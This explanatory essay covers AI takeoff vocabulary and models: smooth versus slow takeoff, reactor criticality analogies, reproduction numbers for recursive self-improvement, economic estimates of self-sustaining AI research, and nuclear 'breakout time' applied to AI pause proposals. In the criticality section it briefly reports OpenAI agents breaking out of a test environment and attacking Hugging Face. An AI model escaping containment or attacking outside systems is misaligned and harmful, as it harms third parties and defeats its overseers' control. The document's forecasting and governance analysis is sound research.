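Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong, revived the complaint in 2024 with *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. He blamed this partly on the fact that Christiano, who he thought had popularised the term, happened to expect both smoother progress and a later arrival, so people learned the two ideas together. Arnold weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average, because early AI helps to build later AI.

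Arnold preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and would also have accepted "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they have too many syllables for people to keep using them. When a reader complained that someone who wants to change the vocabulary should choose one replacement, he answered that he had tried to choose three years earlier, got stuck and published nothing. He put up a poll, which grew to nine pairs of terms. At one point in the discussion, "smooth" or "gradual" and "sharp" or "abrupt" were in the lead.

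Some readers saw nothing wrong with the old terms. One compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The driver may arrive first, but nobody would say that flying is slower. Another reader replied that if a friend calls to ask how soon you can be in New York, you will confuse them by saying that the fastest flight gets in at five o'clock and the slowest at two. The first reader conceded that people mostly discuss takeoff when they are talking about when AI will arrive, and that "fast" is a bad word to use in that context.

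A stronger criticism was that "smooth" describes the wrong property. On this view, the time between the first AI systems that could transform the world and generally superhuman systems matters most for safety. Suppose that training the first kind of system takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations and training the second takes 10^34. Even if progress were entirely smooth, the second system could follow the first within a year, because a developer would need only about three times as much computation. That takeoff could also be decades away. Arnold at first doubted that the distinction mattered, but became less sure as he thought about it. His proposal clears up the confusion between smoothness and speed, but people still need a second word for the takeoff's duration and a date for its arrival.

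Others objected that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" are as misleading as "slow", because they also suggest that ordinary people will have time to notice and respond. One reader argued that a change that looks smooth on a researcher's graph could strike everyone else as abrupt, and suggested naming takeoffs after where the improvement happens, in the economy or inside one closed system. Another suggestion was to ask whether AI will cause an economic boom before it can do something drastic in the physical world, such as releasing a virus. Arnold thought such names relied too heavily on one theory of how takeoff works. He also worried that if one side promotes terms that favour its own views, the other will do the same. He objected to "slow" only because people would predictably misunderstand it.

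### Measuring the length

Arnold's critics also asked for numbers. One observed that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and others if it lasts more than six months. A simple remedy is to name the unit and speak of a days-long, months-long, years-long or decades-long takeoff. Few people would take "a months-long takeoff" to mean that AI is far away. But two speakers who agree on "months-long" may still be measuring from different starting points.

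In a 2023 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson regarded "slow takeoff" as a poor name. He instead asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He called the starting point "fairly arbitrary" but gave reasons for it. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could meet a 5 per cent threshold, and at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy.

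Davidson estimated the length of the takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) the later system needs, and his best guess was 10,000 times as much. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which he thought would probably be more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. The takeoff would last 5.7 years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. Allowing for his uncertainty about both numbers, and assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 50 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than three years and about 25 per cent to one of less than a year.

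The choice of tasks makes a large difference. When Davidson counted only tasks in AI research and development, again from 20 to 100 per cent, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff of less than three years fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent. His opinion about AI had not changed, but he expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so the period he measured started sooner, when progress was still slower.

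A second ambiguity is whether "takeoff" refers to what AI can do or to what people use it for. Davidson's measure covers only what AI can do. He guessed that capabilities would take about three years to go from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, but that companies and governments would need about ten years to make the same change in their use of AI, even if the systems are safe to use. The same future could therefore be called a three-year or a ten-year takeoff, depending on which is measured. Davidson also gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first systems capable of disempowering humanity appear. Although he expects progress to be fairly gradual, this estimate supports Yudkowsky's complaint about Christiano's test, because it suggests that economic statistics may show very little until it is too late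 for them to be useful.

Davidson's measure also has a weakness, which his report discusses. Machines may already have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, when most worked in farming, without coming close to automating everything. AI could likewise reach 20 per cent by methods that go no further, and the measure would then count a takeoff as having begun when it had not. Even so, people who disagree can use his measure to identify which number they disagree about. Forecasters have since proposed other milestones with the same aim.

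### What "continuous" means

Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because he often found, when he asked, that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant something he had not expected. He included his own definition of "continuous takeoff", a term he had seen in an AI alignment newsletter, as a path roughly in line with what one would expect by extrapolating from past progress. He adapted the definition from the researcher Katja Grace, who measured a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If the best score on a test had been rising by two points a year and a new system raised it by twenty at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity.

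Forecasters use "continuous" differently from mathematicians. In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no breaks, however steep it is, so a rise from today's AI to superintelligence within an afternoon could be continuous. Developers release models one at a time, so the ability of the best available model goes up in steps. A mathematician would call that discontinuous, but forecasters call it continuous as long as the steps are about the expected size. Some of Barnett's readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" because of this difference.

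Barnett himself raised a further difficulty, that whether a change counts as continuous depends on which period one extrapolates from. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have failed to predict the industrial revolution. He also noted that Christiano's two categories leave out people who think world output will never double within a year. He called their position "no takeoff" and distinguished it from the belief that nobody will ever build superintelligent computers.

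Yudkowsky objected to arguments from continuity on the grounds that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth results. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, added only a little new technology to earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go performance. Anyone who predicts a continuous takeoff therefore has to specify what will be continuous, such as spending on computers, test scores or effects on the world.

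People also take "continuous" to mean "slow", the reverse of the mistake that worried Arnold. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who took some comfort from each new GPT model being better than the last by a predictable amount. The post replies that if the final transition happens very quickly, people will have little time to make superhuman systems safe. Davidson similarly estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that takeoff would last less than a year, even without sudden jumps in progress.

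### Whether usage changed

Nobody seems to have counted how often forecasters use each term, and the examples are mixed. Within days of Arnold's post in September 2024, a commenter linked to it under another post, whose title predicted "slower takeoff speeds". People were still linking to Arnold's post in June 2025, for example in a piece about AI and economic growth. That same month, Altman described technological progress as "one smooth curve" in *The Gentle Singularity*, though he may not have taken the word from Arnold. Both "smooth" and "gentle" have the drawback of describing how the change will look or feel without specifying how long it will take.

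In 2026, Luuk was still writing about "fast takeoff". In their paper that September, Chan and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their definition is closer to the proposal to name the unit than to Arnold's. Writers who want to be precise can increasingly quote durations and dates, which may be why no replacement for "slow" and "fast" has become standard.

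### Did the wording mislead policymakers?

Arnold's most serious claim was that the terms "slow" and "fast" would confuse policymakers who heard them as they began to pay attention to AI. He predicted that the terms would quite likely lead many of them to plan as if a smooth takeoff were far off, and he offered to bet money that the terms would have real consequences.

In OpenAI's 2023 strategy essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a charitable reconstruction of the argument, two outsiders had to guess that Altman probably meant a takeoff that was continuous as well as slow. They used both words because a takeoff can be continuous and very short, or can proceed by jumps over a long period.

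The argument depends on both properties. Altman wanted a slow takeoff because it gives people more time to solve safety problems and adapt, and smoothness alone does not provide that time. He wanted AGI early because companies could coordinate more easily at the time and there was less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. According to the reconstruction, a month during takeoff is also worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and governments tend to regulate in response to things that have already happened. One reader objected in the comments that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so a company cannot simply choose it but can certainly make AGI arrive earlier.

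A legislator who heard only that OpenAI favoured a slow takeoff could easily have taken this as a promise of restraint, although the company was arguing for reaching AGI soon. But there appears to be no documented case of an official making this mistake, or postponing a decision because "slow takeoff" sounded remote. That is weak evidence against Arnold, since officials rarely write down what they took a word to mean. The documented misreadings come from people who follow the subject closely, including Arnold himself. They show that the term is easy to misunderstand, but they don't show how many policymakers ever heard it. Researchers could test Arnold's claim by telling one group of officials that experts expect a slow takeoff and another group that experts expect a smooth one, then asking both by what year they think new laws need to be in force.

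## Criticality and the reactor analogy

Forecasters who name a cause for takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, and many of them describe it in words from reactor physics. They ask whether AI research has "gone critical" or is close to "critical mass". "Critical" is a more exact word than "explosion" or "takeoff", because physicists define it by a number. It is also easy to misunderstand, because in ordinary English a critical situation is a dangerous one, but the reactor in a nuclear power station is critical whenever it is working normally.

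### What "critical" means in a reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus usually releases two or three new neutrons. Some leak out of the reactor, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

- A reactor is subcritical when k is below 1. The reaction dies away unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. Each neutron from outside leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.
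- It is critical when k equals 1, and the reaction then continues at a steady rate.
- It is supercritical when k is above 1, and the reaction grows exponentially.
- It is prompt critical when the neutrons that appear at the instant of fission are enough to keep the reaction going by themselves.

Over 99 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are prompt. The other 0.65 per cent or so appear between a fraction of a second and more than a minute later, when fragments of the split nucleus decay. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so any growth is slow. Above that value, it can grow on prompt neutrons alone, and therefore faster.

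The first reactor shows how much difference the delay makes. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago from graphite and uranium, and on December 2, 1942 they made it slightly supercritical. Yudkowsky, who has used this pile to explain recursive self-improvement, puts k that day at 1.0006. Each generation was then 0.06 per cent larger than the last, and the number of generations in a doubling was

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156

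If a reaction grows by 0.06 per cent per generation and a generation lasts 0.1 seconds on average, the reaction doubles in just under two minutes. Textbook values for uranium-235 put the average nearer 0.08 seconds, which gives about a minute and a half, so his figure is roughly right. With prompt neutrons alone, a generation in a graphite pile lasts around a thousandth of a second, and a reaction growing at the same rate per generation would double in little more than a second. The delayed neutrons gave Fermi's team time to read their instruments and push the control rods back in.

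Operators of a power station raise k slightly above 1 to increase the power, then return k to 1 and hold it there, often for months. A critical reactor can produce half a watt, as Fermi's pile did, or a billion watts. The word describes whether the reaction is growing, shrinking or steady, not its size. Physicists' term "prompt critical" comes much closer to describing the dangerous condition. The Chernobyl reactor was in that state when its power surged within seconds in 1986.

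### From Turing's pile to the self-improvement loop

Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while discussing the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He wrote that an idea put into such a machine is like a neutron that enters a pile below critical size and causes a disturbance that dies away. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical too, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and left the question open.

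Turing's imagined pile had no control rods. He wrote that in a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely keep growing until it destroyed the pile. His comparison treated "supercritical" as both the opposite of "dull" and a route to destruction, and people who use the analogy today tend to combine the two meanings.

Yudkowsky replaced the ideas in Turing's analogy with improvements to an AI system. On his account, the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. A small change in that number, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, could separate a system whose gains peter out from one whose gains keep multiplying. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he named "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Good's argument lacked a premise about these returns,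 which Yudkowsky's account supplies.

In a pile with k at 0.9994, the chain reaction dies out without an outside source of neutrons, but AI below the threshold would keep improving because people would go on doing research. Subcritical AI development is therefore like a subcritical reactor with a strong neutron source beside it. As k approaches 1, the reactor multiplies the neutrons from the source many times over. AI could likewise speed up human research a great deal even if the self-improvement loop could not sustain itself.

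In popular use, "criticality" no longer refers to a number. People who argued in the summer of 2026 about whether AI had crossed a critical point usually meant the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, after which nothing would stop the process. But full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for criticality, since a loop with people in it could sustain itself and a fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns. The idea that nothing could stop the process does not come from reactor physics either, because operators routinely shut reactors down.

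That July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Some commentary then redefined the critical point as the point at which AI stops following the rules people set, rather than the point at which it can train its successors. Rule-breaking may be the more urgent worry, but it has no equivalent of a reactor's multiplication factor. A system could break out of a test while contributing nothing to AI research, or speed up research greatly while obeying every instruction.

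The reactor analogy has advantages over "explosion". A reactor has operators, so the analogy can include the people who decide how fast to go. It also distinguishes the chain reaction from the containment building around it, which does not affect the multiplication factor k. In a reactor, at least, k can also be measured.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, tries to give AI research an equivalent of k. He applies it to the whole system that produces new models, including the researchers, computers and testing procedures, and not to a single program that rewrites itself. He writes x for AI's ability at research, based on how much more cheaply than before it can complete a fixed set of tasks to the same standard. His equation for progress is, in words,

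rate of progress = basic pace of research × how easy the next step is × help from AI

Three quantities determine whether the loop amplifies itself.

- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, approval and training and reaches the next system.
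- Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly research gets more difficult as AI improves.

Suppose that AI gets slightly better than it would otherwise have been. The improvement makes later research more productive, by an amount that depends on χ times a, but it also uses up one of the easier steps, which slows later research by an amount that depends on σ. The recursive reproduction number compares the two:

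R = χa ÷ σ

The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The basic pace of research cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both the effects that help progress and those that hinder it. In this model, a company that doubles its number of researchers therefore makes faster progress without bringing R any closer to 1.

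In Burtsev's scenarios, AI today has x = 0, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. If a is 3, R = 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. When x rises by 0.1, better AI multiplies research productivity by about 1.16, but harder problems multiply it by about 0.82. The combined factor is about 0.95, so the next step comes more slowly. If a is 6, R = 1.5. The same rise in x then multiplies productivity by about 1.35 through better AI, and the combined factor is about 1.11, so the next step comes sooner.

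R also changes as AI improves. Burtsev assumes that χ rises towards 1 as AI becomes more capable, and that research gets harder without limit as x approaches 1, the most that current methods can achieve. He places AGI at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence at x = 0.8. His formulas then give these values:

| AI capability, x | Closure, χ | Hardening, σ | R if a = 3 | R if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
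| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a = 3, the system is supercritical only between about x = 0.1 and x = 0.3, well before it reaches AGI. Even this brief period has a lasting effect. AGI arrives after 12.9 years instead of the 24 it would take without AI's help, and superintelligence after 24.7 years instead of 96. With a = 15, superintelligence arrives less than six months after AGI. With a = 0.5, the system never becomes supercritical, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without AI's help.

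Burtsev assumes a limit to what current methods can achieve, so every episode of self-amplification ends. A new architecture or theory could move the limit outwards and raise R at once, so AI, unlike an explosive, could go through several bursts of self-amplification with slower periods between them.

### Why nobody might notice the crossing

When R is just above 1, the effect builds up slowly because each improvement only slightly more than replaces itself. At the starting pace of research in Burtsev's scenarios, where an improvement takes half a year to return as better research, an extra improvement would take about 170 years to double if R were 1.05, and about 18 years if R were 1.5. During that time, progress would look like the ordinary acceleration that comes from larger budgets.

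A steep rise in test scores may come entirely from more chips and more staff, with R well below 1. A graph of capabilities over time therefore can't show whether the loop amplifies itself. That requires measuring, over several generations of models, whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

Faster research makes a supercritical loop amplify more quickly, but only up to a point, because each improvement has to pass through the development cycle before it helps. With R at 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, an extra improvement cannot double in much less than ten months, however much computing power a company buys. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

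### Several laboratories together

Two pieces of uranium can each be subcritical alone but become critical when placed side by side, because neutrons that would have escaped from one enter the other. Burtsev finds the same possibility among AI developers. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number, R, of 0.7 on their own, and each receives another 0.4 from the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. R for the pair is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so they are supercritical together although neither is alone. If they shared half as much, R would be 0.9. For larger and less symmetrical groups, Burtsev calculates R as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix showing how much each developer gains from itself and from every other.

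He compares three hypothetical arrangements: strong companies that share little, weaker companies that share a great deal, and rival blocs of countries that spend heavily but are slow to pick up each other's advances. The blocs reach AGI first, after about 9 years, but take another 4.5 to reach superintelligence. The weaker companies put in the least effort and reach AGI after 9.8 years, but need only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence. A regulator who checks one company at a time could miss this effect of sharing. Taken literally, the model also implies that open publication contributes to criticality, which many researchers will dislike, since openness also helps outsiders find faults in the systems.

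All these results follow from Burtsev's assumptions, and almost none of the inputs are measurements. The threshold at R = 1 follows mathematically from his equations. He chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, and says that no direct estimates exist for a, for how research gets harder, or for how quickly closure rises. He set the basic pace of research so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with expert surveys, and regards half a year as a plausible development cycle. The dates are therefore illustrations, and nobody can yet say what R is for any real company.

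### Does the loop already sustain itself?

Economists have used data to study the same threshold. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on a number usually called r. As quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it so far. If AI does all the research, and twice as good software means twice the workforce, then each doubling of software takes as long as the one before when r = 1, about 71 per cent as long when r = 2, and twice as long when r = 0.5.

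Eth and Davidson estimated software progress by how much less computing power developers need for the same result. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, they estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. If research effort doubled every year over the same period, r would be 2, and if it doubled every four months, r would be about 0.67. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put r above 1. The central estimates in the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions are also above 1.

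Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that each roughly triples every year, which makes the return 1.
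- The response of capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5, when they measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests.
- The response of research effort to better AI is the increase in effective research for each extra ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

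Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and the product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. On this estimate, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it would have to be to reach criticality. Cunningham and colleagues also think it is getting stronger.

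The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues regard the fourfold figure as very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At 1.4, the same calculation would give a product of about 0.14, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may have grown faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months.

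In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They also explain why they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Unlike "self-sustaining acceleration", which comes with a test, it has no agreed meaning. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for research done without humans.

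Eth and Davidson's estimate is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the loop is too weak today. The return to research in Cunningham's formula is in effect the same quantity as r. When AI does only part of the research, the other two numbers in the formula can together bring the product below 1. If AI did all of it, doubling AI's efficiency would double the research workforce, and r alone would determine whether the product exceeds 1. The two groups still disagree about the return, which Cunningham and colleagues put at exactly 1, the threshold.

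Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, and he points to OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, although benchmarks suggest that such models can reliably finish tasks that take people hours. He also notes that Anthropic's figures show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

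These records are good evidence that full automation is some way off, but weaker evidence about criticality, because a loop can sustain itself with people in it. In Burtsev's terms, χ can be high while humans check every result, provided they check quickly and let the good ideas through. A model that needs help once an hour may still make its users far more productive.

A more recent METR study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. Critics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.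 However, companies also use a great deal of computing power for experiments. One would expect a doubling of speed from a loop just above the threshold, but also from one well below it that has strong human research to multiply.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent. If AI makes it free, the total falls by only half, and further progress depends on the other process. They also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks with checkable answers, such as optimising code, without accelerating similarly in abilities that matter to the wider economy.

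### Generation time and delayed neutrons

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that models of AI growth have neglected how long each round of growth takes. The reproduction number measures only how much each round adds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term taken from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In AI research, it is the time between one system and the better one it helps to build.

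Many economic models treat improvement as continuous, and in these models AI capability becomes infinite at a definite date if the feedback is strong enough. Ord shows that this result disappears if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, a level of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The level is still finite after any finite number of rounds, and only a finite number of rounds fit into a year.

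Growth could reach infinity only if the rounds got shorter quickly enough. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord considers this very unlikely, because training, experiments and chip manufacturing all take some minimum time. He thinks growth might instead speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they cannot get any shorter, and eventually level off.

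Slow steps in AI development have a similar effect to delayed neutrons in a reactor. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed, but these lengthen the average generation roughly a hundredfold, which gives the operators time to act. A training run of several months or a week of safety tests also gives people time to act. Such steps limit how fast a supercritical loop can amplify, but they do not make it subcritical.

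The similarity also suggests a danger, because delayed neutrons restrain a reactor only while the chain reaction needs them, and beyond prompt criticality it doesn't. The equivalent in AI would be a loop that sustained itself through its quick steps alone, such as agents repeatedly rewriting the software around a model without training a new one. Ord doubts that this would go far, since such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. But that is a judgment about what is likely, whereas the delay in a reactor follows from the physics of the fission fragments, which no operator can change. AI companies can shorten their training runs and tests, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could speed up training and experiments enough for progress to keep accelerating.

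Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which the companies could do more easily than estimate R. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of infinite growth. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### "Critical" as a grade of danger

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. This use of "critical" is unrelated to chain reactions. In the April 2025 version, a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open up new routes. The labels resemble those security specialists use to grade software flaws from low to critical.

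In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reaching it does not imply that Astra had started to improve itself, though a reader who knows the word "critical" from debates about self-improvement could easily take the announcement that way.

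OpenAI's framework makes the confusion harder to avoid, because it also has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version defines that level by full automation of AI research. One sign of it is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This criterion tests speed, so on Burtsev's analysis AI could speed up research fivefold while the loop remained subcritical, and a loop that had just become supercritical would not meet it.

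## Breakout time, a nuclear treaty term applied to AI

"Breakout" has two meanings in debates about AI. One is escape, as when a program breaks out of a test environment like a prisoner from a cell. The other comes from arms control, where a government breaks out when it decides to ignore the rules and rushes to build what they forbid. Its breakout time is how long it would take to build it after that decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made this measure famous, and people who want to limit AI have since borrowed it.

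### What negotiators counted in Iran

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, but weapons designers want uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Iran raises the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Its breakout time was how long it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), analysts usually put that amount at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a benchmark set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

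Breakout time depends on a country's centrifuges and on how much partly enriched uranium it already has. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and at 20 per cent that number has fallen to four.

The deal reduced both the number of machines and the amount of material, according to figures from the Washington Institute and the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* and *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

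| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | more than 19,000 | 6,104 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent | 7,154 kg | 300 kg |
| Uranium enriched to almost 20 per cent | 196 kg | none |
| Estimated breakout time | 2–3 months | about 12 months |

The limits on Iran's centrifuges and on its uranium stockpile make each other more effective. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that Iran would need roughly 30,000 of its oldest centrifuges to break out in four weeks if it started with 1,800 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. With only the permitted 300 kilograms, it would need about 65,000.

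American officials chose one year because they thought other countries would need that long to organise a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who also found the number helpful for explaining the deal and "selling it politically".

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By May 2025, US military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". Iran could have diluted its uranium or shipped it abroad, but its engineers would still have known how to run better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that this knowledge could put a one-year breakout time permanently out of reach. The breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had complied, because the deal let Iran expand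 enrichment in later years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected it to fall to four months by the thirteenth year.

The estimates covered only the time needed to enrich the uranium. Turning it into a working weapon takes more time, and people often confuse the two periods. According to Bulin's *Iranʼs ability to create nuclear weapons has not diminished, even despite war*, Reuters reported in May 2026 that US intelligence thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon. Israel National News' *US report* called the same figure Iran's "breakout time". It is not comparable with the earlier "less than one week", which was only the time to enrich the uranium for a bomb.

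The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use factories it had declared to inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Iran would more likely use secret ones, since the IAEA would almost certainly notice a breakout at a declared site. Without inspectors, it is also uncertain what uranium and plants Iran would start with. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA could not verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was.

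Breakout time also measures what a country can do, whatever it intends. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb.

### A pause with a margin

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asked how countries could lengthen breakout times for AI. In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, an online proposal used the idea to design a pause. Its author argued that even a harmless model can give someone too much of a head start on building a dangerous one, so governments should design the pause by working backwards from the danger.

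1. They define the forbidden capability. The author suggests fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, or the ability to help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.
2. They estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get there from the best permitted model, using the chips it could obtain.
3. They limit models and chips so that this would take at least two to three years.
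4. They tighten the limits when something shortens that time. If someone leaks a more efficient training method, for example, they might withdraw the best permitted model and fall back on the one before it.

The author wants to be confident of at least one year of breakout time, but AI progress is hard to predict, so the author asks for two to three. Aiming for three years and getting one would be better than aiming for one and getting four months.

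The author estimates that full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away, so a freeze at today's level would leave too little time. The proposal therefore suggests destroying at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Developers have already published the weights of other models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the author thinks these are six to eight months behind the leaders, so destroying the leading models would add only about that much time. The total margin would be roughly 18 to 32 months at today's pace. To be sure of two years, governments would also have to restrict chips.

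The plan for catching cheats relies mainly on the chip supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 a year, for $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single supplier, Zeiss, for the optics. Inspectors could track these machines more easily than centrifuge parts, which several countries make. Governments would also have to ban research into more efficient algorithms and monitor the chips that companies already own. The author leaves the details of chip monitoring to others and does not estimate how quickly inspectors would discover a hidden project, which readers would need to know to judge whether two years is long enough.

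The author concedes that Iran had no bomb when it signed, whereas companies already own a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips. The author also concedes that AI models help to build their successors, so each stage may take less time than the last, while every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work. This second contrast is partly wrong, because the last stage of enrichment is much the quickest, which is why Iran's 20 per cent uranium worried negotiators so much. But uranium cannot design a better centrifuge, and an AI model may be able to do the equivalent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warned that if existing systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with few chips.

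### A draft treaty and its numbers

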